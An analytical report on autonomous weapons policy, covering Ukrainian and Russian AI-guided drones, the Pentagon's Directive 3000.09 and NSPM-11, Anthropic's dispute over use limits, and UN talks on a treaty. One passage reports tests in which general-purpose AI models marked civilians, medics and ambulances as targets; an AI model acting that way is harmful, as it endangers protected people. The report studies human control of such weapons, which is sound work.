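The size of the gain also depends on the pilot. CSIS heard that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30% to 50% of the time. A Ukrainian official gave the same range for most units in 2024, and as low as 10% for new pilots, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A success rate of 70% to 80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times that of a pilot at 30% to 50%, and seven or eight times that of a beginner at 10%, so the technology matters most for people with little training. CSIS found that they can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day.

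A captain in a National Guard brigade told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control. A pilot quoted by Euromaidan Press called AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more formal trial. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving armoured vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls, and two hits counted as a pass. Six companies passed. That is a low bar, since a system that hits half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The published criteria covered only whether a drone could hit the vehicle, not whether it would break off for an ambulance or obey a late order to stop.

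The number of these drones has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules, by its own count. Drones under full human control were still far more common at that point and caused most battlefield wounds. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for those that attack supply lines. In September 2026 a defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

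The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold in less than a year. It gives no starting number, so the actual number of strikes is unknown.

### What officials say about human approval

Ukraine's defence ministry says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Its rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media. The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no legal definition of such weapons. The ministry could therefore change its promise without asking parliament.

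The promise appears to be true for most drones. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that most drones still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called the current state "task-level autonomy", meaning that software handles individual tasks such as tracking and the final approach.

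There are exceptions. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says that in 2024 ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to any operator, programmed to attack whatever they found. He says crews who flew over the area afterwards saw that the drones had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. His account is the only evidence for these deaths. Fedorov, who as a minister in 2025 wanted to develop "every stage of autonomy", has since said that Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's rules unless the rules exempt tests.

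Human approval can also become weaker even when it is still formally required. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), reporting for Radio Svoboda, quote an enthusiastic description of a system that detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a square around it, even if the operator hasn't noticed it. In that case, the crew reviews the machine's choice, whereas Lipa and Bober had found the building themselves. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is a "nonsensical argument" because operators are under pressure to defer to the AI. His criticism applies much better to this target-detection system than to the strike at Borysivka.

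CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* summarises remarks from April 2025 in which President Putin called AI the defining factor in future weapons and said he wanted it in automated command systems. The summary mentions no commitment to human approval. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably already used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts found no equipment in captured V2Us that would let an operator control them.

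On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, another type of Russian drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence that no operator was guiding it: the drones in the group had cameras and small computers but no antennas, and none was sending radio signals. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, though American reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones. According to The Insider, operators had picked the petrol station, and software trained to recognise propane tanks picked the exact point to hit. The drone then failed to get round a nearby building and exploded.

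A human pilot might have avoided the building, but would then have hit the propane tanks, possibly killing more people. The civilians were in danger mainly because somebody had decided to attack a petrol station in a city, although autonomy made the attack harder to call off.

### What a lieutenant can do that a drone can't

A lieutenant under mission command can understand the purpose of an order. If an ambush is meant to keep a column from crossing a bridge, and the bridge has already collapsed, the lieutenant can see that the ambush is unnecessary. A drone locked on to the leading vehicle would attack anyway, because its software only recognizes the vehicle's appearance. Larger AI models can follow much more complicated instructions, and a cheap module may eventually run a model with some of that ability. But the drone would still need information that the bridge was down, which is difficult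 to get when it can't receive messages.

Software can replace part of a lieutenant's ability to refuse. Some guidance systems already distinguish civilian cars from armoured vehicles, so a manufacturer could forbid attacks on cars. Such a rule covers only what its designers thought of and what the camera recognises. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports that leading AI systems marked civilians, medics and ambulances as targets in tests by researchers at the company Vals AI. Those were general-purpose models rather than drone software, but the results suggest that greater ability alone doesn't make a system refuse. A drone could also break off its attack whenever it lost contact with its operator, which would restore human control but allow jammers to protect targets again.

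A machine might report back better than a person. A frightened officer may forget or lie, whereas a drone can record everything its camera sees. Investigators read the code in the Zaporizhzhia drone's computer and learned what it was trained to attack. But a drone can't send its recording through jamming, and an explosive drone usually destroys the recording when it explodes. The crew at Borysivka needed a second drone to see what theirs had done.

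A machine cannot replace the lieutenant as someone to hold to account. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot. After an attack like the one at Borysivka, responsibility is easy to assign because two named people chose the building. For a drone that selects its own target, Small Wars Journal (2026) asks whether the programmer, the commander who launched it or the government that permitted the test is responsible. The commander is the best candidate, having chosen where and when to release it. But holding the commander responsible is fair only if the commander had been told what the drone would attack and how often it was wrong.

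Delegation to junior soldiers and delegation to machines also affect each other. Mission command assumes that superiors have reason to trust their juniors' judgement. Onboard tracking lets an army give lethal drones to soldiers after a day's training, which teaches them how to lock on to a target but not when to hold fire. Patriot missile crews had a similar problem in 2003.

### From emergency to routine

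Drone makers developed onboard tracking mostly in the third year of the war, after jamming had made their earlier drones unreliable, rather than as an emergency measure in the first weeks. Junior officers also did not simply keep the freedom they had in 2022, judging by the chief sergeant's appeal more than three years later. Ukraine is therefore a poor example of an army that relaxes control in the opening phase and never restores it.

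Machines have nonetheless taken on more of the work at each stage, including in attacks that are not urgent. CSIS described how Ukrainian crews prepared to strike Russian oil refineries with the Lyutyi, a long-range drone. An operator received a minute-by-minute plan of 15 to 20 pages for a target more than 1,250 kilometres away, then flew the final approach mainly by hand. In June 2026, Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* summarised a ministry account of long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for that approach. People still do the planning, which takes most of the time, but they no longer take a final look at the target before the strike.

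As autonomous guidance becomes routine, its use tends to spread. Drone schools now teach it, factories build it into new drones, and the army is giving the modules official codes so that it can buy them in bulk. Each side also has to assume that the other will give its drones more autonomy. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December Russia attacked Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find and strike targets without an operator.

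The National Guard's turn to fibre-optic cable shows that an army can also regain human control in the middle of a war, when doing so helps it hit the target. Cases where Ukraine or Russia kept a person in control when doing so made their forces less effective are harder to find. By August 2026, more than four years after the invasion, Ukraine's defence ministry had approved guidance systems for purchase but had not adopted a policy on when a drone may choose its own target.

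## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons and the UN talks

Since 2012, the United States has had a written policy on weapons that choose their own targets. Ukraine still has no such policy. The US policy, Directive 3000.09, sets conditions for building and using weapons that can attack without a human in the loop. It doesn't ban any weapon or require a human in the loop. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version by early September, but three months after that deadline the Pentagon did not appear to have published it. Governments have also been discussing an international rule at the United Nations (UN) for more than ten years, and in November they extended the talks by two years.

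### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's current rule, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. It binds only US forces, but foreign weapons can also illustrate its categories.

| Class | What it does once switched on | Example | Senior review before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Attacks only targets that an operator has selected | A Ukrainian drone that follows the lorry its pilot marked | Not required |
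| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and attacks targets while an operator can stop it | A Patriot in automatic mode | Required, except for some defensive uses |
| Autonomous without supervision | Selects and attacks targets with no operator able to stop it | Russia's V2U drone, if CSIS is right about it | Required for any lethal weapon |

A weapon is still semi-autonomous if its operator selects a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks, instead of a single target. It is autonomous if the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, because the operator has then chosen only a type of target.

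The line is less clear for missiles that look for their target after launch. A crew might see an armoured column, fire at the stretch of road it will reach in two minutes, and rely on the missile's seeker to find it. The directive treats this as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the column. If a bus gets there first, the missile may hit the bus, which nobody selected. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

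### What the directive requires of people

All of these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns about such weapons.

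Even Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026, one official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited it as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". US forces may usually work that way, but the directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can attack "without further intervention by an operator".

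The Pentagon's rule sets specific requirements for design and testing. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the weapon's safety features still work.

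Some of these rules address the problems behind the Patriot accidents of 2003. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such controls might have helped the tactical director who ordered launchers to be ready without realising they would then fire. The armed services must also certify that operators have trained to use their judgment.

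Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

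Under this system people exercise much of their control before a war starts. Suppose a commander sends drones to destroy any missile launcher they find in a 10-by-10-kilometre area of empty desert over the next two hours. The drones could satisfy the directive if they had passed their tests and reviews, but they would probably fail Article 36's standard because nobody would consider each attack individually.

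The directive's flexibility makes sense for a ship under missile attack, where nobody could consider every shot. But the rule requires only "appropriate" judgment, and the officials who approve a weapon also decide what is appropriate for it, so outsiders can hardly tell when the Pentagon has broken the rule.

### Exceptions for sudden attacks and urgent needs

Some weapons don't need the senior review, including those for situations in which people have the least time to react. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". They may fire automatically only at equipment, not people. They must still pass their tests and allow appropriate human judgment.

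As written, the exemption seems to allow automatic fire at crewed aircraft, since an aircraft is equipment, but the case for allowing this is much weaker than it is for ballistic missiles. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that protect US drones and uncrewed vessels, and for these the attack doesn't have to be sudden. This second exemption is harder to justify, because a drone has no crew to save and one that fires back by mistake could start a clash between two countries at peace.

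In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. One official could remove the main high-level check in the first days of a war, when commanders are most likely to ask for a waiver. The general requirements for testing would still apply, but senior officials would no longer have to verify that they had been met. Without a waiver, commanders in the field need approval before turning an exempt defensive weapon into one that searches for targets.

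The directive also excludes mines, cyber weapons, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. Decision-support software is not a weapon, so the directive's review did not cover Maven's role in the war with Iran. A building listed in an old database can become the target of an approved strike without anyone using an autonomous weapon.

### A new directive that has not appeared

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum urging the armed forces to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", NOTUS reported. On 5 June Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year.

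NSPM-11 calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. It never mentions human judgment. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. The Pentagon could keep the old standard and still comply, but the memorandum does not instruct it to.

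Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the short deadline. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and the deaths of civilians in countries that host US forces. Those countries might then restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. This is a strong military argument for slower approval, since the United States relied on Kuwait's airspace in the war with Iran and lost three fighters there in one night.

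Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it fields. Commanders have good reason to reject a weapon that might shoot down their own aircraft. But the Army had the same incentive and still relied too much on the Patriot's automatic mode, so that incentive may not be enough.

Later in June, news broke of a change in targeting doctrine, the guidance on how US forces choose and approve targets. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, relayed what was apparently a Bloomberg report based on internal Pentagon documents. According to the article, humans initiate actions under the current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible shift to systems in which AI does so under human control. The article also said that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might make fully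 autonomous systems necessary. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that the changes resulted from years of study.

The exact wording matters, and Sputnik's version is a Chinese translation of an English report. If it is accurate, the doctrine describes a possible future without authorising it. Even so, it would be a considerable change, from a human in the loop to something closer to a human on the loop.

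No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a new version without releasing it, since NSPM-11 doesn't require publication. The 2023 version should still apply until a replacement takes effect.

The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with reorganising its drone forces. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating and described its mission as building uncrewed forces rapidly and at low cost (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

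### The Senate committee's bill

Congress could put the directive's main requirements into law, so that a defense secretary could not rewrite them alone. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

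Such records would have helped settle some of the arguments about Gaza. The bill would also create a central collection of failures and near misses, which could show, long before a war, how often a weapon makes mistakes.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. Republicans accepted a text based largely on a Democratic bill. The draft would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets. It also gives much of the responsibility for testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds, and the legal duty to test thoroughly will achieve little without staff to do it.

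In June, NOTUS reported that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. It had probably not become law by the end of November. The committee's draft would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and in its memo of 30 November the Pentagon was still planning in case Congress did not pass the legislation its own new command needed.

### Anthropic and the limits a supplier may set

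A company that supplies AI can also try to limit its use. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

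Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out in future. The government argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. NSPM-11 addresses the same fear by requiring contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called this the memorandum's most striking provision.

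The memorandum's stated aim is to have AI tools available "when they matter most", which presumably means when an attack begins. Suppose an air defence staff uses a model to decide which batteries should cover which cities, under a contract that forbids its use in "autonomous weapons". Once missiles are in the air, an officer should not have to wonder whether a Patriot in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon, or telephone the supplier to ask. This is a reasonable worry, because people disagree so much about the definition.

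This argument is stronger against vague limits and remote off switches than against all limits. The two sides could agree before a war that missile defence is allowed, and a written limit need not give the supplier a technical way to stop the system. A language model is also unlikely to be what fires an interceptor when only seconds remain, since the Patriot has done that without one for decades.

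The ban on unapproved changes would support human control, because a supplier that silently updated a model could invalidate the Pentagon's earlier tests. But a supplier may also be the first to discover that its model fails in a dangerous way. Under NSPM-11, it could warn the government but could not withdraw the model on its own.

The more basic question is who should set the limits. Elected governments answer to voters for how they fight and companies do not, so it would be odd for a contract to be the country's main rule on autonomous weapons. But the law and the directive leave the Pentagon wide discretion, and a company is normally free to decide what it will sell. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier, but it went further and declared Anthropic a risk.

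The courts have disagreed about the designation, though neither was deciding whether a weapon may select its own targets. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

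### What governments agreed in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The members can adopt a new rule only if all of them agree. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands worked on the elements of a possible agreement.

The UN group's draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit states from attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and from making or acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. Much of this repeats existing law, since attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon. The main addition was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase whose meaning delegates had argued over in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental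 Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). "Context-appropriate" is about as open to interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate", but "control" goes further than "judgment", because a commander can use good judgment in releasing a weapon that nobody can then control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, In den Bosch told delegates, according to a United Nations transcript. By then they had changed the phrase to "control and human judgment", but states still disagreed about what it would oblige them to do. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations record, that the phrase did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use and created no new legal standard.

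The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was more positive. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the draft report in August as reflecting areas of convergence. The same month, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, renewed their call for binding rules. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quoted their warning that a race towards greater autonomy was "already well underway". Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had acknowledged in March that states would realistically miss that date, ThePrint reported.

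The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators argued over a few words until after 4 a.m.

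States agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The conference's Swiss president told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Campaigners called it watered down, while a diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained of the obstacles that military powers had imposed but said a binding protocol "remains a possibility".

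States at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have moved from discussing possible elements of an instrument to working on the instrument itself, with a deadline. But any one of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can still block the result. Some observers want a separate process outside the CCW, which could produce a strong treaty much sooner, though probably without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

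### Why military powers resist a binding rule

Countries with the technology are reluctant to restrict themselves, according to The New Indian Express. Türkiye's position also reflects the legal argument that existing law already covers these weapons. That law forbids indiscriminate and excessive attacks, whether a person or a machine selects the target. But it doesn't specify how much a person must know about each attack, which is the main thing a new rule could settle.

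Military powers also fear that their rivals would not comply with a treaty. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told NOTUS that US policy has to account for what adversaries are doing. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, a treaty that only the United States obeyed could leave its forces slower than the enemy's.

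Yet each country would gain if its rivals kept human control. An enemy whose officers check a warning is less likely to attack because of a software fault, and one whose leaders can stop their weapons is able to keep a ceasefire. Suppose that a side which delegates to machines gains 3 points through speed if its rival does not, and the rival loses 3. Suppose also that whenever one side delegates, both lose 1 point because of accidents and unwanted escalation. The scores are then:

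| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 2 |
| A delegates | A 2, B −4 | A −2, B −2 |

Each side does better by delegating, whatever the other does. But if both delegate, their speed advantages cancel out and both end up worse off than if neither had. Each side also gains 4 points when its rival doesn't delegate, regardless of its own choice. So each government has a self-interested reason to want a treaty, even if it doesn't care about the other's civilians.

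The result depends on speed being worth more than the danger it brings. If the loss from accidents were 4 points instead of 1, neither side would want to delegate, even without a treaty. If speed gained almost nothing, as in an attack on a factory that can't move, a country could keep human control on its own and lose little. A treaty is most useful for weapons whose speed gives one side an advantage but leaves both in more danger. Governments will also be most tempted to keep these weapons.

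### How anyone would check

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't see whether a person approves each launch. A Patriot missile battery looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode. A software update may be enough to let a drone attack without a person's approval, and a government could install it on thousands of drones the night before a war.

Wreckage sometimes provides evidence of whether a person was guiding a weapon. The missing antennas on the Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia suggested that nobody was guiding them, but finding an antenna would not have proved that anyone was. Watching the weapon in action may not help either, because a drone that keeps diving after its link fails could have chosen its own target or be following one that its pilot marked.

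Records of who approved each strike would be better evidence, and the Senate committee's bill would require US systems to keep some of the information inspectors would need. But a government could falsify such records. It would also be reluctant to show a rival how its weapons recognise targets, since the rival could use this knowledge to deceive the weapons.

In the example above, a country that secretly delegates scores 2 if nobody finds out. If its rival discovers this and delegates as well, both score −2. A country therefore gains on average by cheating unless the chance of discovery is above 50%. Even a chance above 50% may not deter cheating at the start of a war, because the discovery may come too late. A country that obeys the treaty for ten years and changes its software the night before the war may get what it wanted before its rival has examined any wreckage.

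Armies train their soldiers to follow the law of war even though much of it has no inspectors. The Pentagon adopted Directive 3000.09 without any promise from Russia or China to do the same. It had its own reasons to want weapons that stay within the area their commander chose and stop when an operator tells them to. A careful army would give up little under a treaty that required at least this much, even if its enemies cheated.

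## Proposals for fitting human control to the speed of a war

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but doesn't specify what is appropriate for a captain who has 20 seconds to stop a missile or a minister who has an afternoon to decide. One proposal would change the human role as the danger changes. Another would guarantee people at least five seconds to decide. A third would have commanders make their decisions before the fighting and program them into the weapons. Two professors at the US Army War College doubt that human approval can work at machine speed. Each proposal suits some decisions better than others.

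### A human role that shifts with the danger

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026), a research fellow at the US National Defense University, argues that no single arrangement for human control suits a whole war. Annett would keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a side to a course it can't easily leave, and on the loop where speed matters more. In a third arrangement, "near the loop", people adjust the aims and thresholds that guide the machine. Authority would move among the three as tempo, uncertainty and the risk of escalation change.

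Annett and a colleague, James Giordano, developed the idea in April 2026 for the Institute for National Strategic Studies. They described five levels of autonomy, from software that gathers data to systems that direct themselves. They also proposed compulsory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. For example, a ship's software might move its drones freely but need human approval before firing at a vessel with people on board.

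Their position on approving strikes seems to have changed. An earlier version of the model, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* from the same institute (INSS), required immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. But in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Annett and Giordano call relying on human approval of lethal force "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time a person is asked to approve a strike, the machine has already positioned forces and ranked targets, so the person can choose only from the remaining options. They propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand.

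They explain this with an idea from signal processing. *A*(*f*) stands for the machine's behaviour, sorted by how fast each part of it changes. A ban on hitting the mainland hardly ever changes, for example, while a ship's evasive turns change every few seconds. A weighting *W*(*f*) preserves the slow parts and turns the fast ones up or down, much as an equaliser does with bass and treble. The result, *S*(*f*), is what the machine actually does, although the essay's diagram labels *S*(*f*) as the supervisory constraints. The essay gives no worked example or test, and at this stage the idea is closer to an analogy than a design.

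The basic idea still fits the false alarm of June 1980, when bomber crews could start their engines at once but a launch would have had to involve senior people. However, tempo and escalation risk often rise together. Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when the risk is high and allow more autonomy when time is short. A launcher that may carry a nuclear warhead and could fire in five minutes meets both conditions, and their model has no rule for which should take priority. Except in defence against weapons already in flight, escalation risk probably should, even though a navy that follows this rule will sometimes lose a ship because it waited.

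### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Under the plan in ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives examples of such systems, including equipment that protects a tank by destroying an incoming rocket within milliseconds.

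ARI argues that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that they gain little from having more than about seven. Five seconds is in the middle of that range. These figures come largely from research on drivers taking back control of an automated car, so the proposal depends on what that research measured.

In the main study, *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the viewers placed the cars on a map and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

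| What viewers had to judge | When longer clips stopped helping |
|---|---|
| How many cars there were | About 7 seconds |
| Where the cars were | About 12 seconds |
| How fast they were moving relative to the viewer | Not even by 20 seconds |

ARI's seven seconds therefore matches only the easiest of these judgments. None of the clips lasted five seconds. The three-second figure resembles a result from a small pilot study, in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to drive. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, and the minimum was three seconds. Lu and colleagues could not recommend one period for all situations, because the time needed depends heavily on how complicated the traffic is. They also warned that the times they found might be too short for real drivers, because the viewers were alert and knew what they would have to report.

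A bored missile crew late in a shift is probably more like a distracted driver. Research cited by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) suggests that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to understand the situation again. Drivers also vary greatly, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to switch to manual control in tests described in The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. Five seconds would have been plenty for the fastest driver, but the slowest needed about five times that.

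Some of this applies to combat. Viewers took longest to judge how things were moving, and the crew of the Vincennes got a similar judgment wrong. But the viewers only had to say where the cars were and how they were moving, not decide whether a taxi was an enemy in disguise or whether killing its driver would be lawful. The driving studies are therefore good evidence that one or two seconds is too little, but they can't show that five is enough.

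ARI also says that waiting becomes harmful after about ten seconds, but its evidence doesn't fit the claim. It relies on *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), in which 24 volunteers fought a simulated infantry battle with a map of where friendly soldiers were. When the map was ten seconds out of date, the volunteers shot significantly more friendly soldiers, even if they knew about the lag. They still hit more than 90% of enemies. Nobody had to wait ten seconds before firing, so the experiment shows the danger of old information. That danger might even be a reason to wait for an updated position before shooting.

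The Tornado shootdown of 2003 is also inconclusive. ARI writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds, but according to the British account, the crew had about a minute. ARI accepts that time is not enough without training and a display that shows the reasons for a recommendation.

A more serious problem is that the rule requires a delay but doesn't ensure that the operator has time to consider each recommendation. If 12 recommendations arrive at once and all become available for approval five seconds later, the operator has had an average of 0.4 seconds for each. If each one gets its own five seconds, the last waits a minute. Congress would have to choose between these, and the second would do much more harm in a fast battle. ARI admits that even a single five-second delay would be a disadvantage against a Chinese or Russian system that fires at machine speed.

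The proposal would make human approval the legal default, so a commander who wanted to remove it would have to give a reason. That is a clear benefit, and it has little to do with the choice of five seconds. The risk is that reviewers come to treat five seconds as enough, as some officers in Gaza reportedly treated a limit on civilian deaths as permission to cause that many.

### Decisions made before the fighting

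Another way to give people time is to have them make their decisions earlier. DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result is worth. They would leave the first three mostly to machines and the fourth to commanders. Because a commander can set the values in advance, the system could act at machine speed.

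In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and takes away 500 for losing a fighter. Destroying one carrier without loss is then worth the same as destroying two carriers and losing two fighters. If the commander strongly prefers one of these outcomes, the points need changing. DeWees and colleagues think such numbers would reflect a leader's values better than even the most carefully written orders, though they acknowledge that the software for the other three steps still needs much more work.

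Points are dangerous, however, because a big enough gain can outweigh any loss. If the commander also set −10 for each civilian death, the system would accept 99 deaths to destroy one carrier. Fixed limits prevent this. A commander can restrict where and for how long a weapon may attack, what kinds of target it may attack, and how many. For example, a captain might allow the ship's system to shoot down up to six drones within 10 kilometres until noon.

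The limit on place matters partly because software may fail somewhere new. ARI reports that Maven's image recognition was trained on data gathered in Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it was given images from there. ARI wants suppliers to state the conditions and uses for which a system is not certified, which would help commanders set the boundary. The limit on time stops a weapon from acting on information that is hours old, and the limit on target type keeps it from targeting people. The limit on number reduces the harm when the machine misidentifies targets. If one target in ten is a mistake, 200 attacks would include about 20 mistakes, while six attacks would include fewer than one on average and six at most.

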